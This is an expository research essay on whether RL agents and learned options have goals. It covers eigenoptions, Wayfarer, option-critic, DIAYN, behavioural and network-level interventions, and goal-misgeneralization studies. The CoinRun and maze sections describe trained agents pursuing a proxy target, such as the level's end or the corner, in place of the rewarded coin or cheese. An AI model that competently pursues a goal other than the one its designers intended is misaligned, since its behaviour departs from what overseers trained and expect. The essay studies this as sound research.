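| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e₃ | −0.87 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0 | −0.87 | −0.87 | 0 | 0.87 |
| e₃, normalised | −1.00 | −0.54 | 1.00 | 1.31 | 0 | −1.31 | −1.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 |

The first case is e₃, with an agent that stays put when no move would gain anything. From cell 1 it moves right twice and stops in cell 3, because cell 4 is no higher. If the program records 100 positions, 98 of them are in cell 3. From cell 7 the agent also moves right twice, and 98 of the 100 positions are in cell 9.

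From cell 7, the agent goes right and ends up against the far wall. Someone who saw only the map from cell 1 would predict that it goes left, because they would think the agent wants to be in cell 3. A map from one start can't show both end points, however long the run.

An eigenoption may have no single destination, and this is by design. Machado and colleagues (2023) describe an eigenoption as connecting every state where it can start to *one of* its terminal states, whereas a covering option connects only two states.

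With e₃, looking further ahead would not have removed the second end point. The two peaks are equally high, so, as in the three-square corridor, any discounting makes crossing from one to the other a net loss. A perfect planner with γ = 0.99 would stop at the same peaks as the one-step agent, so we couldn't tell which of the two we were watching, even with maps from all nine starting cells.

The normalised version behaves differently because its peaks are unequal, at 1.31 in cell 4 and 1.00 in cell 9. The one-step agent still goes from cell 7 to cell 9. Moving from cell 9 to cell 4 gives rewards of −0.46, −1.54, −0.31, 1.31 and 1.31, which add up to −0.28 when discounted at γ = 0.9 and +0.24 at γ = 0.99. A planner with γ = 0.9 therefore stays in cell 9, while one with γ = 0.99 ends in cell 4 from every start.

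Here an observer who says "it wants the right-hand wall" has mistaken a local peak for the goal. The assigned reward favours cell 4, and the agent is in cell 9 only because it can't see past the dip. The mistake is easy to make because an occupancy map shows where the agent stopped, but not the height of that place or any other. In the follow-up, Machado and colleagues wrote that an agent which stays in one place has probably reached a "myopic local maximum", yet they also treated that place as the option's goal.

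### The key that no option reached

In Montezuma's Revenge, none of the highlighted options in the follow-up ended at the key. Machado and colleagues thought the likely reason was that the procedure looked only one step ahead. That is plausible, because if every route to the key passes through states with lower values of e, a one-step agent will stop before reaching them, even if e is highest at the key.

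But I find another explanation at least as likely. If the random agent that supplied the network's training data never picked up the key, there is no particular reason for any eigenpurpose to peak there. A better planner would then have missed the key too.

To separate the two explanations, a person could play the route to the key by hand while the program records the value of every eigenpurpose along the way. If one of these values dipped and then rose to a high peak at the key, that would suggest the problem is that the option looks only one step ahead. If none of them rose near the key, the fault would lie in the data or the learned features.

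### Why short sight can't explain Freeway by itself

Machado and colleagues suggested that looking only one step ahead might also explain the follow-up's failure in Freeway. But option #445 came from the same one-step procedure and scored 28 points in that game, so one-step execution can't be enough to cause failure there.

Methods that looked further ahead make the explanation even harder to accept. Bellemare and colleagues tested two planning methods that used the emulator to search for sequences of actions that would raise the game's score. Breadth-first search tries every sequence up to a limit, while UCT focuses more on the promising ones. Together they beat the learning agents and the simple baselines in 49 of 55 games, but not in Freeway. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* reports that the Brute also did badly in Freeway.

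| Method | How far it looks ahead | Reward | Freeway score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | About a third of a second | Game score | 0.0 |
| UCT | Further, along promising branches | Game score | 0.4 |
| The Brute | Whole sequences of actions | Game score | 1.1 |
| Option #445 | One frame | Eigenpurpose | 28 |

The comparison favours option #445, which was picked from 1,024 candidates. The pattern still makes sense, because Freeway gives no points until the chicken has crossed the whole road, so a planner that can't look that far ahead gets no reward to guide it. An eigenpurpose that rises with the chicken's height rewards every step of the crossing, and in this game that helped far more than looking a moderate distance ahead.

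So what went wrong in the follow-up? Several other things had changed:

- The features now came from the screen instead of the console's memory, and the researchers described their network's predictions of the next screen as "quite noisy".
- In 2017 the six chosen starting states had added variety to the data. The follow-up relied on random play, which scores 0.0 in Freeway, so its samples probably show little of the upper part of the road.
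- The learned features may have mostly tracked the traffic, as Wayfarer's smoothest function did until Lintunen and Machado added an objective to prevent it. The cars move in the same way whatever the chicken does in the next frame, so their contribution to the reward is the same for every action. The actions then come out almost tied.

Rough features could also have made looking only one step ahead less reliable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that moving up for one step raises e by 0.1, and that the network's estimate for each action has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The agent then picks the better of two actions only 76% of the time. If it could compare outcomes ten steps away that differed by 1.0, it would almost never choose wrongly. Machado and colleagues may therefore have been partly right about planning, though not for the reason they gave.

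The obvious experiment was to keep the learned features unchanged and train proper policies on them. Wayfarer trains its options using rewards over several steps and estimates of the return after that. But its extra objective also changes the features, so we can't tell from its results whether the option training or the new features mattered.

### Does a purpose require foresight?

A thermostat compares the room's temperature with a setting and switches the heating on or off. Dennett used it as an example of a very simple system that people can describe as having beliefs. The one-step agent similarly compares a few heights and moves to the highest. Both correct for disturbances. For example, if someone pushes the agent from cell 5 to cell 7 while it is climbing e₂, it walks back. But neither computes anything about where it will be later, whereas a planner works out a sequence of moves and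 may accept a loss now for a gain at the end.

An agent that looks only one step ahead has a purpose if that just means tending to return to some state after a disturbance. But it can't choose an action for the sake of a later outcome, because γ = 0 makes it count only the immediate reward. If having a purpose requires such a choice, a map of the agent's movements can't show that it has one.

An agent's behaviour doesn't show whether it looks more than one step ahead. Crossing a dip in e rules out one-step climbing of e, but not of some other function. Every optimal policy picks the action with the highest long-run value, and training can store those values in advance. For example, an agent trained with γ = 0.99 on the normalised e₃ could cross from cell 9 to cell 4 by looking up one number per action.

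The difference should appear when the goal changes, because a planner can work out a new route, while a climber needs a new surface. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a result about agents that can handle many goals. In the paper, an agent takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach this state, then that one", or a choice between sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance.

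Let P be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. For n > 1, the theorem says that the agent's policy alone determines an estimate P̂ with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.5 and the agent handles goals of depth 101 perfectly, the estimate is within 0.07 of the truth. If its failure rate is 50%, the estimate is within 0.10.

The proof offers the agent a choice between two bets. The agent must try the action many times, and it wins the first bet if the outcome occurs at most k times and the second if it occurs more than k times. Its first move commits it to one of the bets. As k increases, a competent agent switches from the second bet to the first, and the switching point reveals P. The theorem assumes a finite environment that the agent fully observes, with fixed probabilities and a route from every state to every other.

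Richens and colleagues prove a contrasting result for agents that optimise only the next step. If an agent is optimal for every goal of the form "be in one of these states immediately after your next action", its policy is still compatible with any value of an individual P from 0 to 1. This is because the agent needs to know only which action is best for each target. The result shows that a short-sighted agent doesn't need a model of its world, though it could still have one.

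We should also be careful about reading purpose into the positive result. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove the policy encodes a model, without showing that the agent uses it to plan. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't fully observe their environment, provided δ is below one half. The extended proof shows that an agent can achieve the goals involved optimally by placing the right bet with its first move and then wandering at random, because nothing penalises it for taking a long time. The competence the theorem requires is therefore mostly skill at judging odds, and an agent that has it needn't look as if it is heading anywhere.

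Neither result applies directly to an eigenoption, which has one fixed reward and doesn't accept goals. The positive theorem doesn't cover even an eigenoption trained to look far ahead, since a single well-learned route needn't encode how the rest of the world works. The Atari agents did have a perfect model of their world, the emulator, but at every step they used it only to get the next frame.

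## Watching trained options in familiar and unseen rooms

Each option in Wayfarer, the 2026 agent from Lintunen and Machado, is a trained policy that picks actions from the screen, without the emulator that options in the early Atari studies used to try out every move. A researcher can therefore put an option in a room it has never seen and watch what it does. This is a harder test than any map of a familiar room, because goals that fit the behaviour equally well in one room can imply different behaviour in the next.

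### How Wayfarer trains its options

Wayfarer estimates six smooth functions of the screen. One is constant and therefore useless, and the other five each give a pair of options, so there are ten in all. Wayfarer trains them by Q-learning, which keeps adjusting an estimate q(x, a) of the return from taking action a when the agent sees x. For the option that raises a function u, the estimate moves towards a target of roughly

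u(xₜ₊₃) − u(xₜ) + γ³ maxₐ q(xₜ₊₃, a).

The first two terms are the reward collected over three steps, and the last is the current estimate of everything that follows. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is weighted at about 37% of its full value. Wayfarer makes about 15 decisions per second of play, so its options take account of rewards seven or more seconds away, unlike the options in the earlier Atari studies.

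This target doesn't depend on what caused u to change. Lintunen and Machado give the example of a timer that counts down regardless of what the agent does. Suppose that u falls by one unit per step along with such a timer. The option for lowering u then earns 3 units every three steps, and if the timer never ran out, its estimated return would settle at 3/(1 − 0.99³), about 101 units, for every action. Because no action is better than another, small errors in the estimates determine what the option does. If those errors pushed the character into a corner, someone watching would probably say that it wanted to be there.

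The training objective that removed the cars from Wayfarer's smoothest function in Freeway is meant to avoid this problem. The network that estimates the functions also receives two screens a few steps apart and has to predict which action the agent took first. The character's position helps with this prediction and the timer mostly doesn't, so training favours features that the agent controls.

The restriction is not strict, though. Lintunen and Machado found that in Montezuma's Revenge the learned functions respond to keys and doors, but also to skulls, laser gates and parts of the status display. Some of these change even when the agent does nothing. The reward behind a Wayfarer option may therefore depend on more than the character's position.

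### What the options do when nothing stops them

In normal use, a Wayfarer option stops with probability 0.2 at every step, so it lasts five steps (a third of a second) on average. Only about 1% of runs go beyond 20 steps. That is too short to see where an option leads, so Lintunen and Machado turned off stopping. The runs they describe are far longer than a single decision would normally produce, but they show what each policy has learned.

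They showed three options from the jungle game Pitfall!, all discovered within the first 20% of training. One travels left and crosses a deadly puddle. Another travels underground. The third travels right, leaping over holes. Each time it falls underground, it climbs back up and continues right. This option is the most informative, because a memorised sequence of moves couldn't recover from each fall.

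In Private Eye, a detective game, a single option learned to find its way through streets, parks and secret passages for almost two minutes, or about 1,800 decisions, while avoiding dead ends. A version saved 6% of the way through training already took the investigator to a gun needed to solve the case. Getting there takes about 600 correct decisions in a row, which is too many to put down to luck. Wayfarer had a median score of 40,468 in this game, against 100 for Rainbow, a standard learning agent without options.

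Still, "it wants the gun" would be a poor description of this option, which moved at random when training began, then covered more ground, then reached the gun. An observer who looked at each stage separately would have named a different goal each time. The option was always rewarded for moving the value of the smoothest function in one direction, but the agent's estimate of that function kept changing. The option had got roughly as far as the gun when a copy was saved.

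### Two options in unfamiliar rooms

Lintunen and Machado tested transfer with a copy of Wayfarer saved after 0.4% of training. By then it had made about 200,000 decisions, equivalent to less than four hours of play, and had seen only the first room of Montezuma's Revenge. They ran two of its options, without further training, from several starting points in familiar and unfamiliar rooms.

Option #9 moves right and goes down the ladder in the first room, and does the same in the next room. Option #8 moves left, using any ropes it meets. In another unseen room it again moves left, and also moves toward the ropes and a pole that looks like a rope. Both options also avoid deadly skulls in the new rooms.

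They call their evidence for the benefits of options "anecdotal", which is fair, because they describe two options out of ten and don't say what the other eight did in the new rooms. But a pool of ten is far better than the 1,024 that the 2017 examples came from. If one aimless option in a hundred looked purposeful, the chance of finding at least two among ten aimless options would be about 0.4%. However, they also chose the game, the saved copy and the starting points, so the real pool was larger than ten.

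In the new room, option #8 went left and used whatever ropes were there. Someone who had watched it only in the first room could reasonably have said that its goal was to reach one particular rope, but that reading would have failed here. If the goal were a position on the screen, the option should have headed for the same coordinates in the new room, where there may be nothing of interest.

This kind of ambiguity is unavoidable with a single room. De Mello Koch, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Transferable Sub-Goals by Hypothesizing Generalizing Features*, give the example of an agent that learns to open a cupboard containing a red ball. Its goal could be to open the cupboard or to see the ball, and it is impossible to tell which from that cupboard alone. They trained several networks to recognise the foot of a ladder in Montezuma's Revenge and pushed them to rely on different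 features. One network attended mainly to the ladder and the player, and another to the lava below the floor. Both features work in a room with lava, but only the first is useful in other rooms.

With labelled examples from a single set of ladders, the best network recognised ladder bases across the game with 70% accuracy, about 20 percentage points higher than an ordinary single network. After training on two sets of ladders, the ordinary network classified 90% of the recorded screens correctly, but an agent that used it as a goal often failed to stop at the foot of a ladder in a new room. Two goals can therefore agree on nearly everything an observer has recorded and still lead an agent to different places.

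### Destination, direction or reflex

There are at least three ways to describe option #8. On the destination reading, it is trying to reach a rope. On the direction reading, it is trying to get as far left as it can, and uses ropes to do so. On the reflex reading, it has a few responses to what is nearby: walk left, grab a rope on contact, and jump when a skull approaches. These readings predict different behaviour in an unfamiliar room.

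| Starting point | Destination | Direction | Reflex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just to the left of the only rope | Turns back to the rope | Moves left | Moves left |
| On a rope | Stays there | Gets off on the left | Gets off on the left |
| At a dead end on the left, where a short walk right leads to a ladder and then further left | Takes any route that leads to a rope | Walks right first | Keeps pushing left |

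The published description already counts against the first reading, because the option uses ropes "along the way" and keeps going. The direction and reflex readings are much harder to separate. The dead end is the best test, because only an agent trying to get further left has a reason to walk right. The dead end has to be unfamiliar, because an agent could have learned the right response to each screen it trained on. The Private Eye option avoids dead ends and the Pitfall! option climbs out of holes, but both had trained for a long time in those games and could have learned these responses that way.

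Avoiding skulls isn't evidence that the option is heading for a rope either, because dying interrupts almost any journey, and an agent would learn to avoid skulls even if it were just going left. Taking a rope is also ambiguous if the rope is the only way across a gap. Testing whether the option is drawn to ropes would require giving it a choice between a rope and an equally good path without one.

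Every Wayfarer option is in one sense a reflex, because it has no memory beyond the last few frames and responds to them in a fixed way. Saying that an option has a "direction" can only mean that its responses are consistent enough for "it goes left" to predict what it does in new rooms, including at dead ends.

Lintunen and Machado could also easily check whether the assigned reward still describes the behaviour in unseen rooms. The saved copy includes the network that computes u, so they could calculate u for every frame of those runs. If u kept changing in the rewarded direction as option #8 moved left, the reward would still describe the behaviour there. If u stayed flat or changed in no consistent direction, the option's habits would have carried over without the reward that produced them, and it would be wrong to explain its behaviour in the new room as pursuit of that reward.

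### What other methods display

Some methods set a skill's destination in advance. Bagaria, de Mello Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Motivated Discovery of Temporally Abstract Graph-based Models of the World*, build a graph whose nodes are abstract states and whose edges are skills, so each skill has a destination by construction. *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes an agent in which one part sets goals for another. Two of the goals it learned in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge were in roughly the same places as a ladder and a key that earlier researchers had picked by hand. As with the rope, we can't tell from one room whether the goal was the key or the spot where it lay.

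Option-critic, a widely used method from 2017, trains everything, including the options, on the task's reward alone. Researchers usually display its options by colouring each square of a grid by how often each option was in control there. This map shows where an option is used, which can be quite different from where it takes the agent.

Chunduru and Precup (2022), in *Attention Option-Critic*, show how misleading a map of where each option is used can be. Their method gives every option a learned mask that hides parts of the input, and penalises masks that are too similar. In the four-room grid, each option then occupies its own area. When they blocked a hallway, the areas stayed the same, and they suggest that the agent only needed to reverse one option's policy. An option that now moves in the opposite direction would look almost the same on the usage map.

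In the underwater game Seaquest, they describe one option as focusing on fish and divers near the middle of the screen and the other on the oxygen bar and the edges. They are right to hedge both descriptions ("appears to", "seems to"), because what an option responds to may not be its goal.

### When options shrink or one takes over

There may also be no separate skills to interpret. Klissarov and colleagues describe two common failures of option-critic, where either options shrink until each lasts a single step or one option ends up running all the time. Single actions are enough to solve any of these tasks, so the task's reward does not encourage the agent to keep longer skills. Klissarov and colleagues consider a general solution an open problem.

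Chunduru and Precup give a four-room grid example in which ordinary option-critic used one of its four options 88% of the time, another 12% of the time and the other two never. Averages can hide this imbalance, since each option's mean usage over ten runs was close to 25% because different options dominated in different runs. Option-critic's options also kept changing after performance had levelled off, so a purpose inferred from one snapshot could be out of date by the next.

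In *When Do Options Help?*, Liu and Jing (2026) examined why option-critic improves when it has more options. Many researchers had taken this improvement as evidence that extended skills are valuable. The learned stopping rule compares the current option with the best one. The current option can never be better than the best, so training only pushes it towards stopping. Liu and Jing then forced every option to stop after each step and measured the average number of steps to the goal in a four-room grid, with the count capped at 1,000.

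| Number of options | Learned stopping rule | Forced to stop every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 962.5 | 963.2 |
| 2 | 821.4 | 822.3 |
| 4 | 377.2 | 384.4 |
| 8 | 117.4 | 122.5 |

The improvement is almost identical when no option lasts longer than one step. The extra options serve as spare copies. In a typical option, about three fifths of the states are stuck on a bad action, because the policy commits to the first action that looks good and stops exploring. With eight options, the chance that all eight are stuck in the same state falls to 4%. When Liu and Jing trained a single option with 10% random actions, it needed 36.5 steps, far fewer than eight options trained without random actions.

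This is a serious problem for anyone inferring purposes from usage maps. If the agent picks whichever option isn't stuck, different options will control it in different parts of the grid. The map could then look like a division of labour even though every option was trained for the same thing and some just fail in different places.

The usual remedy is to penalise the agent for ending an option. Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, point out that a fixed penalty needs careful tuning and that one based on duration can make an option run too long. They set the penalty to the estimated value of the current option minus that of its best alternative, or to zero if the alternative is at least as good. In a navigation task where the goal moved, their agent succeeded in 52% of the first ten episodes after the move, compared with 18% with a fixed penalty. *Scalable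 Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025) instead rewards the agent for varying how long its options run.

Persistence was the original meaning of "purposeful" in this line of work, but these remedies make it weaker evidence of purpose. If the designer rewards commitment, an option may persist because of that reward.

Wayfarer avoids the collapse because its options have their own rewards and a fixed chance of stopping. But the agent doesn't have to use these options. In Montezuma's Revenge, it strongly preferred them soon after it discovered a room, then shifted towards single actions as the room became familiar. Someone who watched only the fully trained agent might see little of the options it had relied on earlier.

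### Skills that are easy to tell apart

Another family of methods prevents skills from merging by rewarding them for being distinguishable. The best known is DIAYN, from Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*. The program picks a skill z at random for each episode, and a second network, the discriminator, guesses the skill from the current state s. The reward is

log q(z | s) − log p(z),

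where q(z | s) is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct skill and p(z) is the probability of picking that skill in the first place. The method also favours random actions, because otherwise a tiny difference between states would be enough to tell two skills apart.

Eysenbach and colleagues prove that, for small grids, the best solution divides the states evenly among the skills, and each skill spends equal time in every state of its share. With three skills in the nine-cell corridor, one would get cells 7 to 9. Its reward is log 3, about 1.10, per step in each of these cells, so the cell next to the wall is worth no more than the other two. An observer who saw the skill leave the middle and remain on the right would probably say that it wanted the right-hand wall, although it has no end point and keeps moving among its three cells.

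In more complex environments, skills are shown as tracks on a plane or as still images of simulated bodies running, hopping and doing backflips. Most of these skills are ways of moving, so it would be odd to ask what place the agent is trying to reach.

Rewarding skills for being distinguishable can discourage them from sharing a goal. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that DIAYN by default discourages two skills from visiting the same state, even when they arrive by different routes. Two skills that reach the same door from opposite sides lose reward at the door, because the discriminator can't distinguish them there. Yet people normally take reaching the same result by different means as a sign of a goal.

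The clearest case of skills that can be told apart but have no destination comes from a simulated fruit fly. Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, trained DIAYN to choose among seven movements, such as walking forward, turning left and grooming. They then fixed the fly's head in place above a rolling ball, in the dark, so that walking took it nowhere. They ran nine skills for 30 minutes each, and the skills differed widely in how often they turned right rather than left, much as nine real flies did.

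A simple classifier also predicted the direction of a turn from the network's activity 8 to 15 seconds earlier, with 82% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. For real flies, the figure from brain activity was 66.5%. Kutscher and colleagues suggest that the activity may simply reflect each skill's lasting tendency to favour certain movements, and the fly's recent movements alone predicted the turn with 75% accuracy. The early prediction therefore does not establish that an intention formed seconds before the turn.

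## Experiments that change the game or the network

If an option is trying to reach a ladder, the agent should take another route when the usual one is blocked, follow the ladder when it moves, and stop going there when the ladder is no longer worth reaching. A device explanation, which treats behaviour as fixed responses to inputs and mentions no goal, predicts that the agent will keep making its usual responses even when they no longer achieve anything. An experimenter can test the two explanations against each other by making a change for which they predict different behaviour.

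The goal explanation makes these predictions only if the agent can notice the change and deal with it. A commuter who misses a detour sign still wants to get home. An agent that fails one of these tests may lack the goal or only the ability, and finding out which often takes a second experiment.

### Two tests from psychology

Animal psychologists faced the same problem with rats that press levers. A rat may press because it expects food, or because the sight of the lever has come to trigger pressing. To distinguish between these explanations, Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation*, gave hungry rats two kinds of food pellet. The rats earned one kind by pressing a lever, while the other kind arrived whatever they did. The researchers then made one kind repellent by pairing it with injections of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. For some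 rats this was the earned pellet, and for others the free one. Finally, the rats got the lever back, but pressing it no longer produced food.

Because no food arrived in this last stage, the rats couldn't learn during it that pressing now led to something nasty. Yet the rats that had come to dislike the pellet they had earned pressed less than the others. They must have combined what they knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the food. Adams reported in 1982 that the effect disappeared with practice. Rats trained for 100 rewarded presses cut back, but rats trained for 500 kept pressing for a food they would no longer eat. An observer who had only watched them press during training would have struggled to tell the two groups apart.

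Devaluation tests whether an agent uses its reward when it acts, which is separate from how far ahead it looks. The 2017 Atari agent recomputed its eigenpurpose at every step, so reversing the sign of e would reverse its behaviour at once. It would pass the test even though it looks only one frame ahead. A trained Wayfarer option acts on stored estimates of the return, so changing its reward while learning is switched off would not change its behaviour. It would fail in the same way as the overtrained rats, even though its training took account of rewards several seconds away.

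The second test removes an obstacle. In *Taking the Intentional Stance at 12 Months of Age*, Gergely, Csibra and colleagues (1995) showed infants an animation of a small circle jumping over a barrier to reach a large circle, and repeated it until the infants lost interest. A control group saw the same jump, but with the barrier placed where it blocked nothing. The researchers then took the barrier away and showed both groups two films, one in which the small circle made the same jump as before and one in which it went straight across.

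Infants in the first group looked longer at the jump, which psychologists usually interpret as surprise, even though they had seen that movement many times and the straight path was new. The control group showed no such difference. Infants apparently expect something with a goal to take the direct route once it is open. The same test could be applied to an option that goes round an obstacle, by removing the obstacle and seeing whether the detour disappears.

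The infants, however, were watching scripted animated drawings, so they applied a sensible criterion and attributed a goal to something that had none. We would expect an agent with a goal to take an efficient path, but an animator can also make a drawing follow one.

### The coin that moved

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tested an agent trained to play the video game CoinRun. The character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which is the only source of reward. The program continually generates new levels, so the agent can't rely on a memorised route. During training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent became good at getting there. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and continued to the end of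 the level, still competently avoiding the hazards.

The assigned reward was known here, and an observer who said "it wants the coin" would have matched it exactly but predicted the wrong behaviour as soon as the coin moved. A trained policy can fit the reward everywhere it trained and still follow some other rule elsewhere. Comparing an attributed goal with the assigned reward, which makes eigenoptions a convenient test case, is therefore not enough when the policy comes from training.

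Counting coins is a poor way to measure the effect, because an agent heading right will run into some of them anyway. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, reports that a standard trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the small difference may just reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison by working out how often an agent would touch an invisible coin by accident. Their agent missed the visible coin a little less often than it would have missed an invisible one, so it may not have been completely indifferent to coins.

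"Move right" and "go to the end wall" still implied the same behaviour. Langosco and colleagues distinguished between them by making the wall passable. The agent walked through the wall all 114 times it reached it, which is strong evidence for "move right".

The network has two outputs, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to it. So the actor's behaviour fits "go right" and the critic's estimates fit "get to the wall", though the reward was for the coin. This result casts doubt on reading an option's purpose from its value estimates, since the estimates and the behaviour came from the same training yet fit different goals.

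Two of their other experiments show that even saying an agent wants a particular object can be ambiguous. An agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 cases, so its target was better described as "the yellow thing" than as "the line". Another agent earned reward by opening chests, each of which needed a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent, which had learned to pursue the means as well as the reward, went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half the keys were now useless.

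The remedy is to separate the candidate goals during training. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level went to coins anywhere.

### Easier games and lower scores

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, made Atari games easier. If people find the new version of a game no harder than the old one, added difficulty can't explain an agent's failure, as it might in a harder game. Their software, HackAtari, overwrites values in the console's memory while the game runs. They tested agents from six learning algorithms on 17 games, without training the agents on the altered versions.

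The table gives scores for two of the algorithms, PPO and IMPALA. Each score is the average of the middle half of the runs.

| Game and change | PPO, original | PPO, altered | IMPALA, original | IMPALA, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still after returning the ball | 18 | −15 | 9 | 6 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 | 0 | 6,244 | 0 |
| Boxing: player coloured red | 99 | −1 | 94 | −3 |
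| Breakout: all bricks red | 391 | 413 | 303 | 247 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball red | 391 | 4 | 303 | 76 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved by three pixels | 1,406 | 1,158 | 11,514 | 8,252 |

In Pong, the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its height is a good clue to the ball's height. When that paddle stopped moving, the PPO agent went from winning by 18 points to losing by 15. Blüml and colleagues conclude that such agents had been using the opponent's paddle to judge where the ball was. Saliency maps had not revealed this, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles.

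But the agent may still have been trying to return the ball and looked for it in the wrong place. Blüml and colleagues describe the agents' policies as misaligned, meaning that they pick the right actions for the wrong reasons. The scores support the part about reasons, since the behaviour clearly depended on something that shouldn't have mattered, but they can't show whether an agent had the wrong goal or was wrong about where things were. In Breakout, turning the paddle and ball red almost wiped out PPO's score, but that is no reason to think the agent had stopped trying to hit the ball.

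Kangaroo is more suggestive. The player is a mother kangaroo who earns points by punching monkeys, collecting fruit and reaching her joey at the top of the screen. With the monkeys and coconuts removed, the way up is safe, yet both agents scored 0, so "It wants to reach the joey" looks like a bad description of them. They may have learned to seek out monkeys; Blüml and colleagues say that agents in this game put killing enemies ahead of the rescue. Or the appearance of a monkey may have become the trigger for their next move, so that they got stuck without one. The score can't distinguish between these explanations, but a record of where the kangaroo went in the altered level could help. CoinRun was more informative because the researchers could see the agent heading competently for somewhere else.

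To check that the changes made the games simpler, the researchers recruited about 130 people online, at least eight for each of 15 games. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and an altered version for 15 minutes each. People did better on average on the altered version in 13 games and worse in two, Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man. They could learn while playing the altered version and the agents could not, which partly explains the contrast between them. The results still show that most of the altered games were not intrinsically harder.

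A newer system allows changes that HackAtari can't make. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), in *JAXtari*, rewrote 45 Atari games from scratch so that experimenters can edit the rules and objects directly. They trained PPO agents on 15 of the games and measured how scores changed on altered versions with

change = ((S′ − R′) − (S − R)) / |S − R|,

where S and S′ are the agent's scores on the original and altered games, and R and R′ are those of an agent acting at random. Subtracting the random scores matters because a change to the game can also make random play more or less successful. A value of −1 means that the agent has lost its whole advantage over random play. The change was negative for most of the alterations, including simplifications. Delfosse and colleagues warn that not every alteration is a meaningful test, because some change the objective or the best strategy.

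The agents in these two studies play whole games for the score, so the results are hard to apply to options. Most eigenoptions also have no equivalent of a drop in score. A comparable study of options would have to record where each option ends, or how much of its assigned reward it still collects.

### Testing what a saliency map seems to show

Atrey and colleagues found in their survey that few claims about saliency maps had been tested. They also ran their own tests using Toybox, a version of some Atari games in which an experimenter can set the position of each object.

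In Breakout, players can knock a tunnel through the brick wall and send the ball behind it, and researchers had often said that agents learn to aim at tunnels. One agent's saliency map highlighted the area around the tunnel. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, and this caused the highlighting, it should also appear when the tunnel is elsewhere. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, and in another test moved the ball and paddle as well. The highlighting varied in strength with the tunnel's position, so the original map was poor evidence that the agent had a general concept of a tunnel.

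In the maze game Amidar, the map often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's character. The researchers froze the score, reset it to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, or made it count down from 3,000. Each change affected how many points the agent earned, and the resets and random numbers clearly hurt its play, but the highlighting hardly changed. Across the tests, the correlation between the highlighting and the change in reward was only between 0.04 and 0.27.

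The intervention proved that the agent used the displayed score, although the map couldn't show how. The number has no effect on the maze or the enemies, but the agent may have treated it as a marker of how far the game had progressed. Nobody could have learned from watching ordinary games that the agent used the score, because the score and the agent's progress always rise together in them. The result also makes the earlier worry about the score and Freeway's option #445 more concrete.

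A third test examined the idea that enemies are highlighted when they come close because the agent has learned to avoid them. Neither 1,000 frames of ordinary play nor moving the enemies by hand showed any substantial link between the enemies' distance from the agent and their highlighting.

These experiments do more to refute inferences from saliency maps than to refute the claim that the agent has goals. In the tunnel experiment, the researchers measured what the saliency map highlighted, not where the agent sent the ball. An agent could conceivably aim at a relocated tunnel even if its saliency map looked different. To test whether the agent aims at tunnels, one would move the tunnel and compare how often the ball goes into it with how often the ball would hit the same spot by accident.

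### Moving the target inside the network

Researchers can also leave the game unchanged and alter a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues did this with a maze agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During training, cheese was always placed within the top right 5 × 5 squares of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes towards the top right corner.

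The researchers first looked for a pattern in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model that used three distances predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time. One of these was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which improved the predictions even after accounting for the length of the walk. The agent has to go around walls, so the straight-line distance has no bearing on how many steps it must take. The agent therefore seems to respond partly to how near the cheese looks, and neither "it wants cheese" nor "it wants the corner" fully describes its behaviour.

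About halfway through the network are 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the maze. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels that were active around the cheese's position. They then ran two kinds of test:

- In 200 mazes, they replaced the activations in these channels with those from another maze. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the agent's likeliest action at the fork changed in 11% of cases. When the cheese was in a different place, it changed in 40%.
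- They set a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value. The agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

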